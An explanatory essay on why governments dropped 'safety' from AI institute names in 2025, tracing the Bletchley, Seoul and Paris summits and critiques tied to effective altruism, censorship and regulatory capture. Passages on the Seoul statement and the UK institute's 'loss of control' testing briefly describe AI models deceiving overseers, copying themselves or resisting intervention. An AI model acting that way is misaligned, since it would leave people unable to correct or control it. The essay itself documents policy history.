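# Why governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025: the Paris AI summit and the renaming of the British and American AI institutes

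## What governments meant by "AI safety" before 2025, and four explanations for the change

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. In the autumn of 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute with "AI Safety" in its name, and by June 2025 both had dropped the word "Safety". On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where investment and adoption came ahead of risk. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement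 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

People disagree about why governments dropped the word "safety." Many say it had acquired a stigma, so officials avoided it whatever they thought of the work itself. Others attribute the change to elections or to rivalry between states. These explanations are hard to judge without first knowing what the word meant, because governments had used it for several largely unrelated things.

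### Bletchley, Seoul and the two institutes

Until 2023, "AI safety" was a term used mainly by researchers. In their AI white paper of March that year, British ministers mentioned existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity) only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". Eight months later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

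The signatories kept their strongest language for "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and agreed to develop tests and a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Fairness, privacy and bias appear earlier in the text, in a long list that also includes "safety". At Bletchley, "safety" therefore tended to mean protection from extreme risks, though not exclusively.

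Sunak had announced the British institute a week before, on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), to the chair of a House of Lords committee. It opened on the summit's last day as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though the AI Security Institute now lists itself under the Cabinet Office. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was called the Foundation Model Taskforce earlier in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, noted those earlier name changes in its newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* and judged that the body's purpose had stayed the same. The name it took in February 2025 is its fourth, so the new name alone is weak evidence that its work changed.

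Industry seems not to have objected to the word "safety". The British government's press release for the opening, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included messages of welcome from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services, and from senior executives at Microsoft and Meta.

The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute in the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to support the department's duties under the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the department. Its first tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to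 provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks and deal with known ones. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. When the institute's strategic vision came out in May 2024, the department summed it up in the phrase "Safety fosters innovation". A year later, the department promoted the institute's replacement as "pro-innovation".

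Governments met again in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Bletchley signatories had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the hosts called this one the AI Seoul Summit. Its texts, which the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), added innovation and inclusivity to safety, and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called the three "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the Union, this time without China, signed a longer statement that was more specific about extreme risks than the Bletchley text. They described models that could help non-state groups to produce chemical or biological weapons, and models that might escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds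 for severe risk ready for the following summit, in France, which the leaders were already calling the "AI Action Summit".

The summit's title had thus dropped "safety" well before Paris, while the institutes were still extending the word's use. On 21 November 2024, sixteen days after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network with "safety" in its name. The Government of Canada published the network's mission statement as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

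### What the word covered

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that served as the institute's founding mandate, defined AI safety as work to understand how AI can do harm, to prevent that harm and to reduce its effects. The harm could be intended or not, could affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. The definition covers both a chatbot that gives biased advice and an AI system that helps someone make a nerve agent.

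Two of the four areas that the ministers wanted the institute to test first concerned extreme risks. Under "dual-use capabilities", its staff would measure how much a model could help a malicious person with cyber-crime, with biology or chemistry, or with acquiring weapons. Under "loss of control", the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and cannot be corrected, they would look for abilities that might make this possible, such as deceiving the people in charge, replicating on its own, or adapting to attempts to intervene. They might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones. In their press release, the ministers placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme" risks.

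Social harms had an area of their own, "societal impacts", which took in biased outputs, systemic discrimination, invasions of privacy, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. This was more than a line on a list. The ministers suggested that the institute might build techniques to find bias in training data and methods to weaken the filter bubbles of personalised assistants, and in 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead the societal impacts work. The border with extreme risks was untidy, though. The ministers put large-scale disinformation campaigns under dual-use capabilities, beside weapons, and put manipulation and persuasion under societal impacts. A later government that wanted to stop "misinformation" work would have found some of it in each place. (The remaining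 area, "system safety and security", concerned the safeguards on AI models and how attackers get past them.)

Regulation is harder to place, because the British institute had no power to regulate. The ministers wrote that it was not a regulator, that it would not declare any system "safe", and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. They also wrote that its research would inform Britain's regulatory framework, and that it might develop methods to verify whether companies complied with that framework. Outsiders could easily confuse this work with regulation. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the American institute as a body to help develop "policy and guidelines for regulating the technology", although NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot forbid a company to do anything. A politician who promised to free AI companies from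 "safety" might therefore have been thinking of rules that neither institute could impose.

The meaning of "security" also changed. In the 2023 mandate, AI security meant protecting AI systems from people who would disrupt, damage or steal them. By February 2025, it meant protecting the country from people who might use AI to harm it. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, applied the word to threats ranging from chemical and biological weapons to fraud. In this later sense, AI security is work on AI risks related to national security and crime. Ministers in 2023 had classed much of this work under safety, as "dual-use capabilities". Officials could therefore rename the institute and keep a large part of its testing unchanged.

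### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Many of its members concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money and of a career, and its donors and members built much of the AI safety field. The largest of those donors is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to a copy of the funder's AI page on the website Longterm Wiki, it has made more than 480 grants. People also moved between the movement and government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the British taskforce, as Byline Times (2023) reported in a hostile article, and he later became head of AI safety at the American institute. Two events hurt the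 movement's reputation. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's best-known donors, had misused billions of dollars of customers' money. Then, on 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Two of the directors had ties to EA, and many in Silicon Valley blamed the movement, although the board said it had dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it.

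### Four explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that the stigma came from EA. Officials who wanted good relations with the industry would then have dropped "safety" to distance themselves from the "doomers", a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The people who made the decisions should therefore name EA or doom as something they were leaving behind, and the cuts should fall on extreme risks, above all on loss of control, the worry most closely tied to the movement. But Sunak and Biden founded their institutes even though FTX had collapsed a year before Bletchley and Byline Times was writing about the taskforce's links to EA days before the summit opened. The stigma was evidently not enough without officials who cared about it, some of whom came to office later. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Open Philanthropy's "propaganda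 money" in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported in November. That is good evidence of hostility in the White House, but it came five months after Lutnick's announcement and cannot establish Lutnick's motive.

The word "safety" could also have acquired a stigma from an association with censorship. To some politicians, government work on bias and misinformation looked like an attempt to police what people, or AI models, may say. If this explanation is right, governments should have dropped projects on bias and misinformation but kept tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control, perhaps under the name "security". This is nearly the reverse of what the previous explanation predicts, so what happened to the extreme-risk work is the best single way to distinguish the two kinds of stigma. It is a better test than officials' statements, because people who avoid an embarrassing word don't always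 explain why.

The third explanation, which does not depend on stigma, is that new governments like to have their own projects. Sunak's Conservatives, who created the British institute, lost power in July 2024, and Biden's Democrats, who created the American one, lost the election that November. If this explanation is right, the change should follow an election and should appear in budgets, plans and laws as well as in names. British events give it some support. According to the New Statesman (2026), Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed its commitment to AI at a meeting in November 2024, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the guest, before Trump took office and before the Paris summit. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) interpreted the American renaming as a shift in national priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But new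 governments cannot explain the title of the French summit, which was in use by May 2024, before either election and under a French president who had held office since 2017.

Geopolitics might explain the change. States that compete with China, or with one another for investment, have a reason to sound welcoming to AI companies, and allies of the United States have a reason to echo its government. If this explanation is right, the officials who made the decisions should talk about China, competitiveness or the alliance, and the timing should follow events abroad, whoever is in power at home. The magazine Computing, in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, interpreted the British decision as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards innovation with less regulation. The dates fit loosely, since Kyle spoke three days after the Paris summit, as Infosecurity Magazine noted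 in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. But Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, so if Kyle was following Washington, he was following its general attitude rather than copying a new American name.

| Explanation | Reasons the deciders should give | What should happen to the work | When the change should come |
|---|---|---|---|
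| Stigma from EA | EA, "doomers", exaggerated fear of catastrophe | Extreme-risk work shrinks, loss of control first; bias work can go on | Once officials hostile to EA hold power |
| Stigma from censorship | Censorship, free speech, biased AI | Bias and misinformation work ends; extreme-risk work survives | Once critics of such work hold power, or their goodwill matters |
| New governments' priorities | Growth, adoption, lighter regulation | Budgets, plans and laws change along with names | After an election |
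| Geopolitics | China, investment, relations with allies | Testing of rivals' models and support for domestic companies grow | After moves abroad, whoever governs at home |

Several of these explanations can be true together, partly because they answer different questions. An election may explain when a government changed course, a stigma which part of the old programme it dropped, and rivalry with China what it adopted instead. Three governments also made separate decisions, possibly for different reasons. Some evidence will fit more than one explanation. If a new administration campaigned against censorship and then ended work on bias, for example, both the stigma from censorship and the new government's priorities would explain the decision. The stigma from EA is easier to isolate, because it alone predicts that governments would cut loss-of-control work first.

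## How "AI safety" gained opponents in Washington

Stigma could have driven the renamings only if people who thought badly of AI safety had influence over the decision. By the end of 2024 there were such people in Washington. They complained that AI safety was a front for effective altruist donors, that "safety" meant censorship, and that safety rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

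Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made early versions of all three complaints in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the fear of AI catastrophe as a cult whose wealthy donors included Sam Bankman-Fried. He warned against "thought police" who would decide what AI models may say. He also borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction while bootleggers backed the ban because it raised their profits. Andreessen argued that in AI, the Baptists were the believers in catastrophe and the bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Each complaint then spread through different people to different audiences.

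### Money from effective altruists

The complaint about donors reached Washington mainly through Politico, in the month Biden signed his executive order on AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and a 1970 law lets such nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. The three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, prepare AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. It had given much more to think tanks that advised the government, including $97 million to a centre at Georgetown University and, in April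 and May 2023, $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation.

The critics Bordelon quoted at most length were researchers who wanted more regulation, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from biased outputs, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". In a later Politico piece, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that effective altruist money was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

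Conservatives used the same reporting for nearly the opposite purpose. Lazzaro (2023) had passed it on to Fortune's business readers within days, and the Daily Caller News Foundation retold it to conservatives as the story of a "left-wing" philanthropic network. On 1 July 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Bordelon's article in a letter to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Relying also on a New York Post article, Cruz wrote that Dustin Moskovitz, "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Raimondo's own department. He also called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that served to justify policing AI. Cruz thought the government was already doing too much about bias, but he was using evidence from researchers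 who wanted it to do more. He also wrote to three other agencies about staff paid by outside sources, as he announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, so he was not singling out the AI Safety Institute.

The people he accused could reply that most of the funding was public. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and Cruz himself cited its grant pages in a later letter. Horizon listed its fellows' placements on its website. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the funder had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that many of its AI grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. But not everything was disclosed. Levine would not say how much more money had gone to the fellows since the first grant. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had also emailed members of another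 donor network a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said that the plan was not yet final.

Many people who worried about AI, such as Raji and Venkatasubramanian, had no connection with the movement. In July 2024, 50 organisations with a wide range of aims, including the Federation of American Scientists (2024), asked the Senate Commerce Committee to give the American institute a basis in law. A trade association for technology companies helped to present their letter. Effective altruists have tended to agree with national security hawks on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

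### Paul Christiano, RAND and the American institute

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited two unnamed sources who claimed that NIST staff were threatening to resign because Raimondo planned to appoint Paul Christiano to the institute. The sources said staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the far future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. No NIST employee made the threat under their own name.

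Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. He also sympathised with the scientists, saying that NIST had always done methodical research on measurement and that an evaluation programme for hypothetical risks was uncharted territory. If he was right, some of their unease was about the work itself, and an appointee with no link to EA might have faced it too.

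Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, naming him head of AI safety on 16 April in an announcement reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum (Phib, 2024, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Ars Technica called the staff opposition "rumors". Its story reached a technical audience through Slashdot under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, although Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute. Suspicion of Christiano extended beyond conservatives, and The Daily Beast described a "wide web" of figures affiliated with effective altruism around the Biden administration's AI policy. His ties to the movement had become a liability in the press by early 2024, but they did not stop a Democratic commerce secretary from appointing him.

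Cruz did not mention Christiano's ties to EA in his July letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published less than three months after the appointment. He mentioned Christiano only in a footnote, as a former OpenAI researcher, to give an example of officials with close links to dominant AI companies. Cruz was the institute's best-placed critic and Christiano its best-known effective altruist, so this omission is evidence against the view that EA was the main objection to the institute.

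The dispute about RAND began earlier, in December 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants that the institute was planning. They complained that the agency was not transparent and had announced no competitive process. The letter named no recipients, but two unnamed people told Politico that RAND was one (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). In their footnotes, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review. Their written objections were about procedure and scientific quality, while journalists emphasised RAND's links to EA. But the lawmakers were not opposed to funding the institute, and in February 2024 three of those who had signed the letter requested an additional $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and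 Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

### "Safety" as another word for censorship

The censorship complaint came from an older dispute about social media. Republicans accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to take down posts about COVID-19 and other subjects in the name of fighting misinformation. On 13 September 2024, Cruz extended the accusation to AI in a letter to Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

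Cruz began his case with Kamala Harris, who as vice-president had named misinformation as a great threat to democracy when she spoke about AI at the time of the Bletchley summit. Biden's executive order then directed NIST to develop standards for AI safety and required developers of powerful models to report their safety evaluations to the government. Cruz argued that companies would therefore have to show how far their models conformed to what he called "woke AI 'safety' standards". He linked this to his other complaints through RAND, whose staff had helped to draft the order. RAND had taken about $16 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI, and had earlier held contracts from the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation.

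Some of his premises were sound, but his conclusion does not follow from them. The Commerce Department had listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks that NIST's guidance on generative AI would help developers reduce, and two RAND researchers had suggested in April 2024 that the government could set requirements for basic content moderation. But a duty to report test results does not give officials the power to reject a model for its opinions, and NIST's standards are voluntary.

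Two months later Cruz turned to the safety institutes. On 21 November, as the international network of safety institutes ended its first meeting in San Francisco, he asked Merrick Garland, the attorney general, to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. GovAI and the British institute were holding a conference in the city that week, and Cruz thought that the law required GovAI to register as a foreign agent. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that technocrats and academics defined the risks to "safety" as disinformation, bias and damage to the environment. He left out weapons and loss of control, and he wrongly called the British institute a regulator. He presented his complaint as one about censorship, but one of his exhibits against GovAI was its apparent influence on a NIST draft about the misuse of "dual-use" models, part of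 the work on extreme risks, which has little to do with speech.

Cruz accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy" and warned that tying American policy to Europe's would leave the United States behind China. He did not mention effective altruism, although GovAI had received grants from Open Philanthropy. When he later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit, he again put "safety" in quotation marks. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the group's "safety" agenda included federal grants to support the "equitable use of AI".

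### Safety rules as protection for large companies

The complaint about competition began as an argument over licences. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt a similar system. Raji told Bordelon that licences would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies would be able to comply. Levine answered that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would spare start-ups with less dangerous systems. Either prediction could come true, depending on the law. If a licence is required only above a high threshold of capability, small developers escape it, but if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models improve, they will eventually need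 one too. AI companies also disagreed with one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that licensing "looks like picking winners".

Neither institute could issue licences, but Cruz applied the argument to the American one. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a permanent basis in law. In his opening statement, published in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz described a scheme in which wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy that shields them from competitors. He called this regulatory capture, meaning an industry's control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. He dismissed existential dangers as theoretical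 but accepted that cybersecurity vulnerabilities were a risk worth guarding against, so an institute that dealt only with "security" would have been easier for him to accept.

MeriTalk reported that Cruz spoke of "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and members of big tech. The day before, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) had reported that technology companies both big and small supported the institute, and that one of Cruz's amendments would replace the bill outright. Regulatory capture would explain the support from large companies, but it less easily explains the support from small ones, unless they had misjudged their own interests.

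Cruz won concessions on "woke" AI and big tech, but he did not stop the bill. According to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024), the committee adopted two of his amendments. His "no woke AI" amendment would stop federal agencies from requiring AI policies to promote critical race theory, and the other would keep people linked to large technology companies from working on AI policy. The committee rejected his attempt to require congressional approval of technology agreements with foreign governments. It then passed the bill (IT Brew, 2024).

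The four texts that he published between July and November 2024 give a rough measure of how much effective altruism mattered to him.

| Text | Effective altruism | Censorship and bias | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Raimondo, 1 July | One sentence, on Moskovitz | A passing remark on "algorithmic discrimination" | The main argument |
| Statement to the committee, 31 July | No mention | Disinformation and bias listed among exaggerated dangers | The main argument |
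| Letter to Matheny, 13 September | A few words on a former OpenAI director | The main argument | A supporting argument |
| Letter to Garland, 21 November | No mention | The main argument, with foreign influence | No mention |

Even in the letter to Raimondo, Cruz used Moskovitz's place in the movement to support a different conclusion, that "large AI technology companies" were pursuing an anti-competitive agenda from inside the administration.

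### Which critics held power by January 2025

The best-known attacks on effective altruism came too late to have caused either renaming. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI in November 2025. In 2026 he attacked Humans First, a group that campaigns among conservatives for limits on AI, calling it "a censorship power play" in a post with more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The group did have a link to effective altruism, since it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and had early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

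By then critics had combined the complaints about donors and about speech. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack on Humans First, claimed that effective altruists had learned to call censorship "safety". The polemics continued into the summer with Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which added that scandals had led many effective altruists to renounce the name. This later rhetoric is a poor guide to the debate in 2024, when Cruz wrote the attorney general a six-page letter about AI "safety" that did not mention effective altruism.

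Several critics had power or access by the time Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The Republicans had won the Senate, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and therefore NIST. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the committee's record of a later hearing, lists him as chairman. In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen's firm, to advise on AI policy. Andreessen said that month that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's residence in Florida. In Paris in February, the new vice-president, JD Vance, repeated the complaints about censorship and incumbents.

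Among these men, Sacks is the strongest evidence for the explanation based on EA. He despised the movement long before he became a senior adviser in the new White House. After the OpenAI board failed to remove Altman in November 2023, he said on his podcast that the affair would "put the nail in the coffin of the EA movement", according to a transcript on the website All-In Predictions (2025). The timing therefore does not rule out that his hostility played a part in the renaming. But predicting that a movement will collapse is far from demanding that an institute be renamed, and Lutnick made that decision.

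The complaints about censorship and large companies could reach Lutnick more directly. Cruz had made them in writing or in committee, about the institute by name, and from January 2025 he led the committee that supervises Lutnick's department. He had made the same complaints in July 2024, when Democrats controlled the committee, but it approved the institute anyway. The election is the most likely reason they carried more weight a year later. Peter Kyle had already renamed the British institute by the time the American one was renamed. None of these critics held office in London, so their complaints could have influenced him only indirectly, if he wanted to get on with the new American government.

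## How France set the agenda of the Paris summit

France chose the name, themes and organiser of the Paris summit months before Americans voted in November 2024. Trump's victory could affect only what was still undecided, mainly the wording of the declaration, the investment announcements and the tone of the speeches. The organisers had their own reasons for giving less attention to risk, and several of those reasons came from a report about the French economy.

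### From a national report to a summit programme

In March 2024, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a panel of experts, delivered its report *AI* (2024) to President Emmanuel Macron. The panel wrote that, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", existing AI systems would not end humanity. It worried about stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, cyber-attacks and disinformation, and described the concentration of AI in a few countries, companies or individuals as a systemic risk. But its greatest fear was economic decline. It estimated that investment in AI was 20 times larger in the United States than in France, and asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. It also proposed a World AI Organization with binding standards, and an international fund of €500 million a year for "public interest AI", such as free and open AI services and independent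 research.

Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former business executive, co-chaired the commission. Macron put her in charge of the summit the same month she delivered the report, according to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025).

The commission distrusted safety rules partly because the rules were American. According to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), the commission's members suggested that talk of extreme risk was helping to justify barriers to entry, which would protect the companies that already dominated AI. They singled out a requirement in Biden's executive order that American providers of computing power report foreigners who train powerful models, which they saw as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them. Pouget noted, however, that American developers had reporting duties too. Ted Cruz also feared that safety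 rules would protect large companies from competition, but his concern was for small companies rather than foreign ones.

The summit's name was in use by May 2024, and Bouverot explained it on 19 July in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). "Safety", she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people from "being on the front foot". She chose "Action" to show that after two summits governments were not "just meeting to meet".

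By then she had also settled much of the programme. Companies, researchers and civil society groups would meet on 10 February and heads of state on the 11th. Public interest AI would be the main result, the future of work would be a major topic, and AI companies would make no new voluntary commitments. She remarked in the same interview that the result of the American election was unknown. Five days later Pouget wrote that France had already "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control, the risks that had dominated Bletchley.

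The French government described its plans to other EU governments on 26 November, three weeks after Trump's election, in a note published as the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). The summit would have five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Working groups had been preparing proposals on these themes since June, so the themes cannot have been a response to Trump's victory. France hoped for three main results: a platform to help more countries build and use AI, measures to make AI environmentally sustainable, and clearer global governance. The platform resembles the fund the commission had proposed in March. The environment had come up only briefly in Bouverot's July interview, but Trump's election is unlikely to be why France gave it more prominence.

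The organisers scaled back one of the commission's ambitions by dropping the World AI Organization. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said that a single governance initiative was "not the answer" and that existing ones should be coordinated instead. Washington's new government would certainly have opposed such a body, but the November note had already mentioned only "clarifying" global governance, and any host would have struggled to get both the United States and China to accept binding standards.

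### What happened to the work on safety

Safety, the main subject of the Bletchley summit, became part of one of the Paris summit's five themes, trust in AI. The French envoy Guillaume Poupard led the work on this theme, which involved more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. In the press kit, the organisers called safety and security "central to trust". They promised results on cybersecurity and on serious risks from malicious use, and scheduled an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would practise responding to cyber-attacks on AI systems. On 3 February, France announced INESIA, which *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) described as the country's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

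Loss of control is absent from the risks listed in the November note, which include misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and the digital divide. That same month the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked the organisers to seek a common understanding of global AI risk, "principally" the risk of loss of control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot told an interviewer that there was no evidence of that risk today. Yet in an article published on 14 February, Bouverot (2025) put "a loss of control" first in a list of concerns about AI. She may have meant society's control over the technology, since the other concerns were concentrated power, jobs and the environment.

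The organisers had new evidence they could discuss. In January 2025 a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, published the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries had backed it. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the organisers had "relegated" the report to a side event while company executives took centre stage. The published programme is consistent with this complaint. It scheduled scientists to present their work at a university campus on 6 and 7 February, before the leaders arrived, and set aside most of the first day at the Grand Palais for "solutions offered by artificial intelligence".

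At Seoul, 16 AI companies had also promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems, and to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks explaining how. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, some did so, but Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu AI of China were among those that had not.

Bouverot had a reasonable argument for not asking companies to promise more. In July she agreed that people have to take voluntary commitments on trust, and she wanted to replace them with technical standards and public reports on how well each company met them. She also wanted governments to publish test results, except those concerning national security. Her plan could have been stricter than the commitments made in Seoul. But the governments in Paris adopted no safety standard, so the Seoul commitments lost prominence before anything had replaced them.

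### Investment, red tape and the rest of the programme

France announced €109 billion of AI investment at the summit, along with plans to reserve a gigawatt of nuclear power for an AI data centre. The EU pledged €200 billion. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money, and companies said they would invest the other €150 billion over five years.

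Attracting investors was part of the plan well before Trump's victory. In her July interview, Bouverot talked about Choose France, an annual event at Versailles where the government courts foreign companies, and said other countries were asking whether the summit could do something similar for them. In the press kit, the organisers advertised to investors France's cheap nuclear electricity and a planned law that would let data centres obtain permits faster.

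Company executives welcomed the change of mood. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

American influence is more plausible in what European leaders said about regulation. Von der Leyen vowed to "cut red tape", according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit*. Macron said Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI only weeks before, and the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek added to the sense of a race. In the week of the summit, the European Commission also withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, though it denied acting under pressure from the Trump administration. But France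 had long wanted lighter rules. During the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, it joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen requirements that critics said could kill companies such as Mistral. Pouget thought France had almost sunk the law. Events in Washington probably made it easier for Macron to call for simpler rules publicly, but he had already been pursuing them while Biden was president.

The programme also covered AI's effects on the environment and jobs, which had little to do with attracting investors. Bouverot opened the summit by warning that AI's effect on the environment was unsustainable, Milmo (2025) reports in *‘Engine of inequality’: delegates discuss AI’s global impact at Paris summit*. The organisers had cited a forecast that the industry's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. They arranged for an observatory of AI's energy use with the International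 Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

They also promoted open models, which anyone can download and adapt. This suited France, since Mistral publishes open models, and it appealed to countries that did not want to depend on a few American companies. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Tech Brew that people had treated open-source AI as a risk a year earlier, and that world leaders now saw openness as essential to safety and competition. DFRLab's judgement that the summit had turned "almost exclusively" to competition is therefore a fair description of the leaders' speeches but not of the whole programme.

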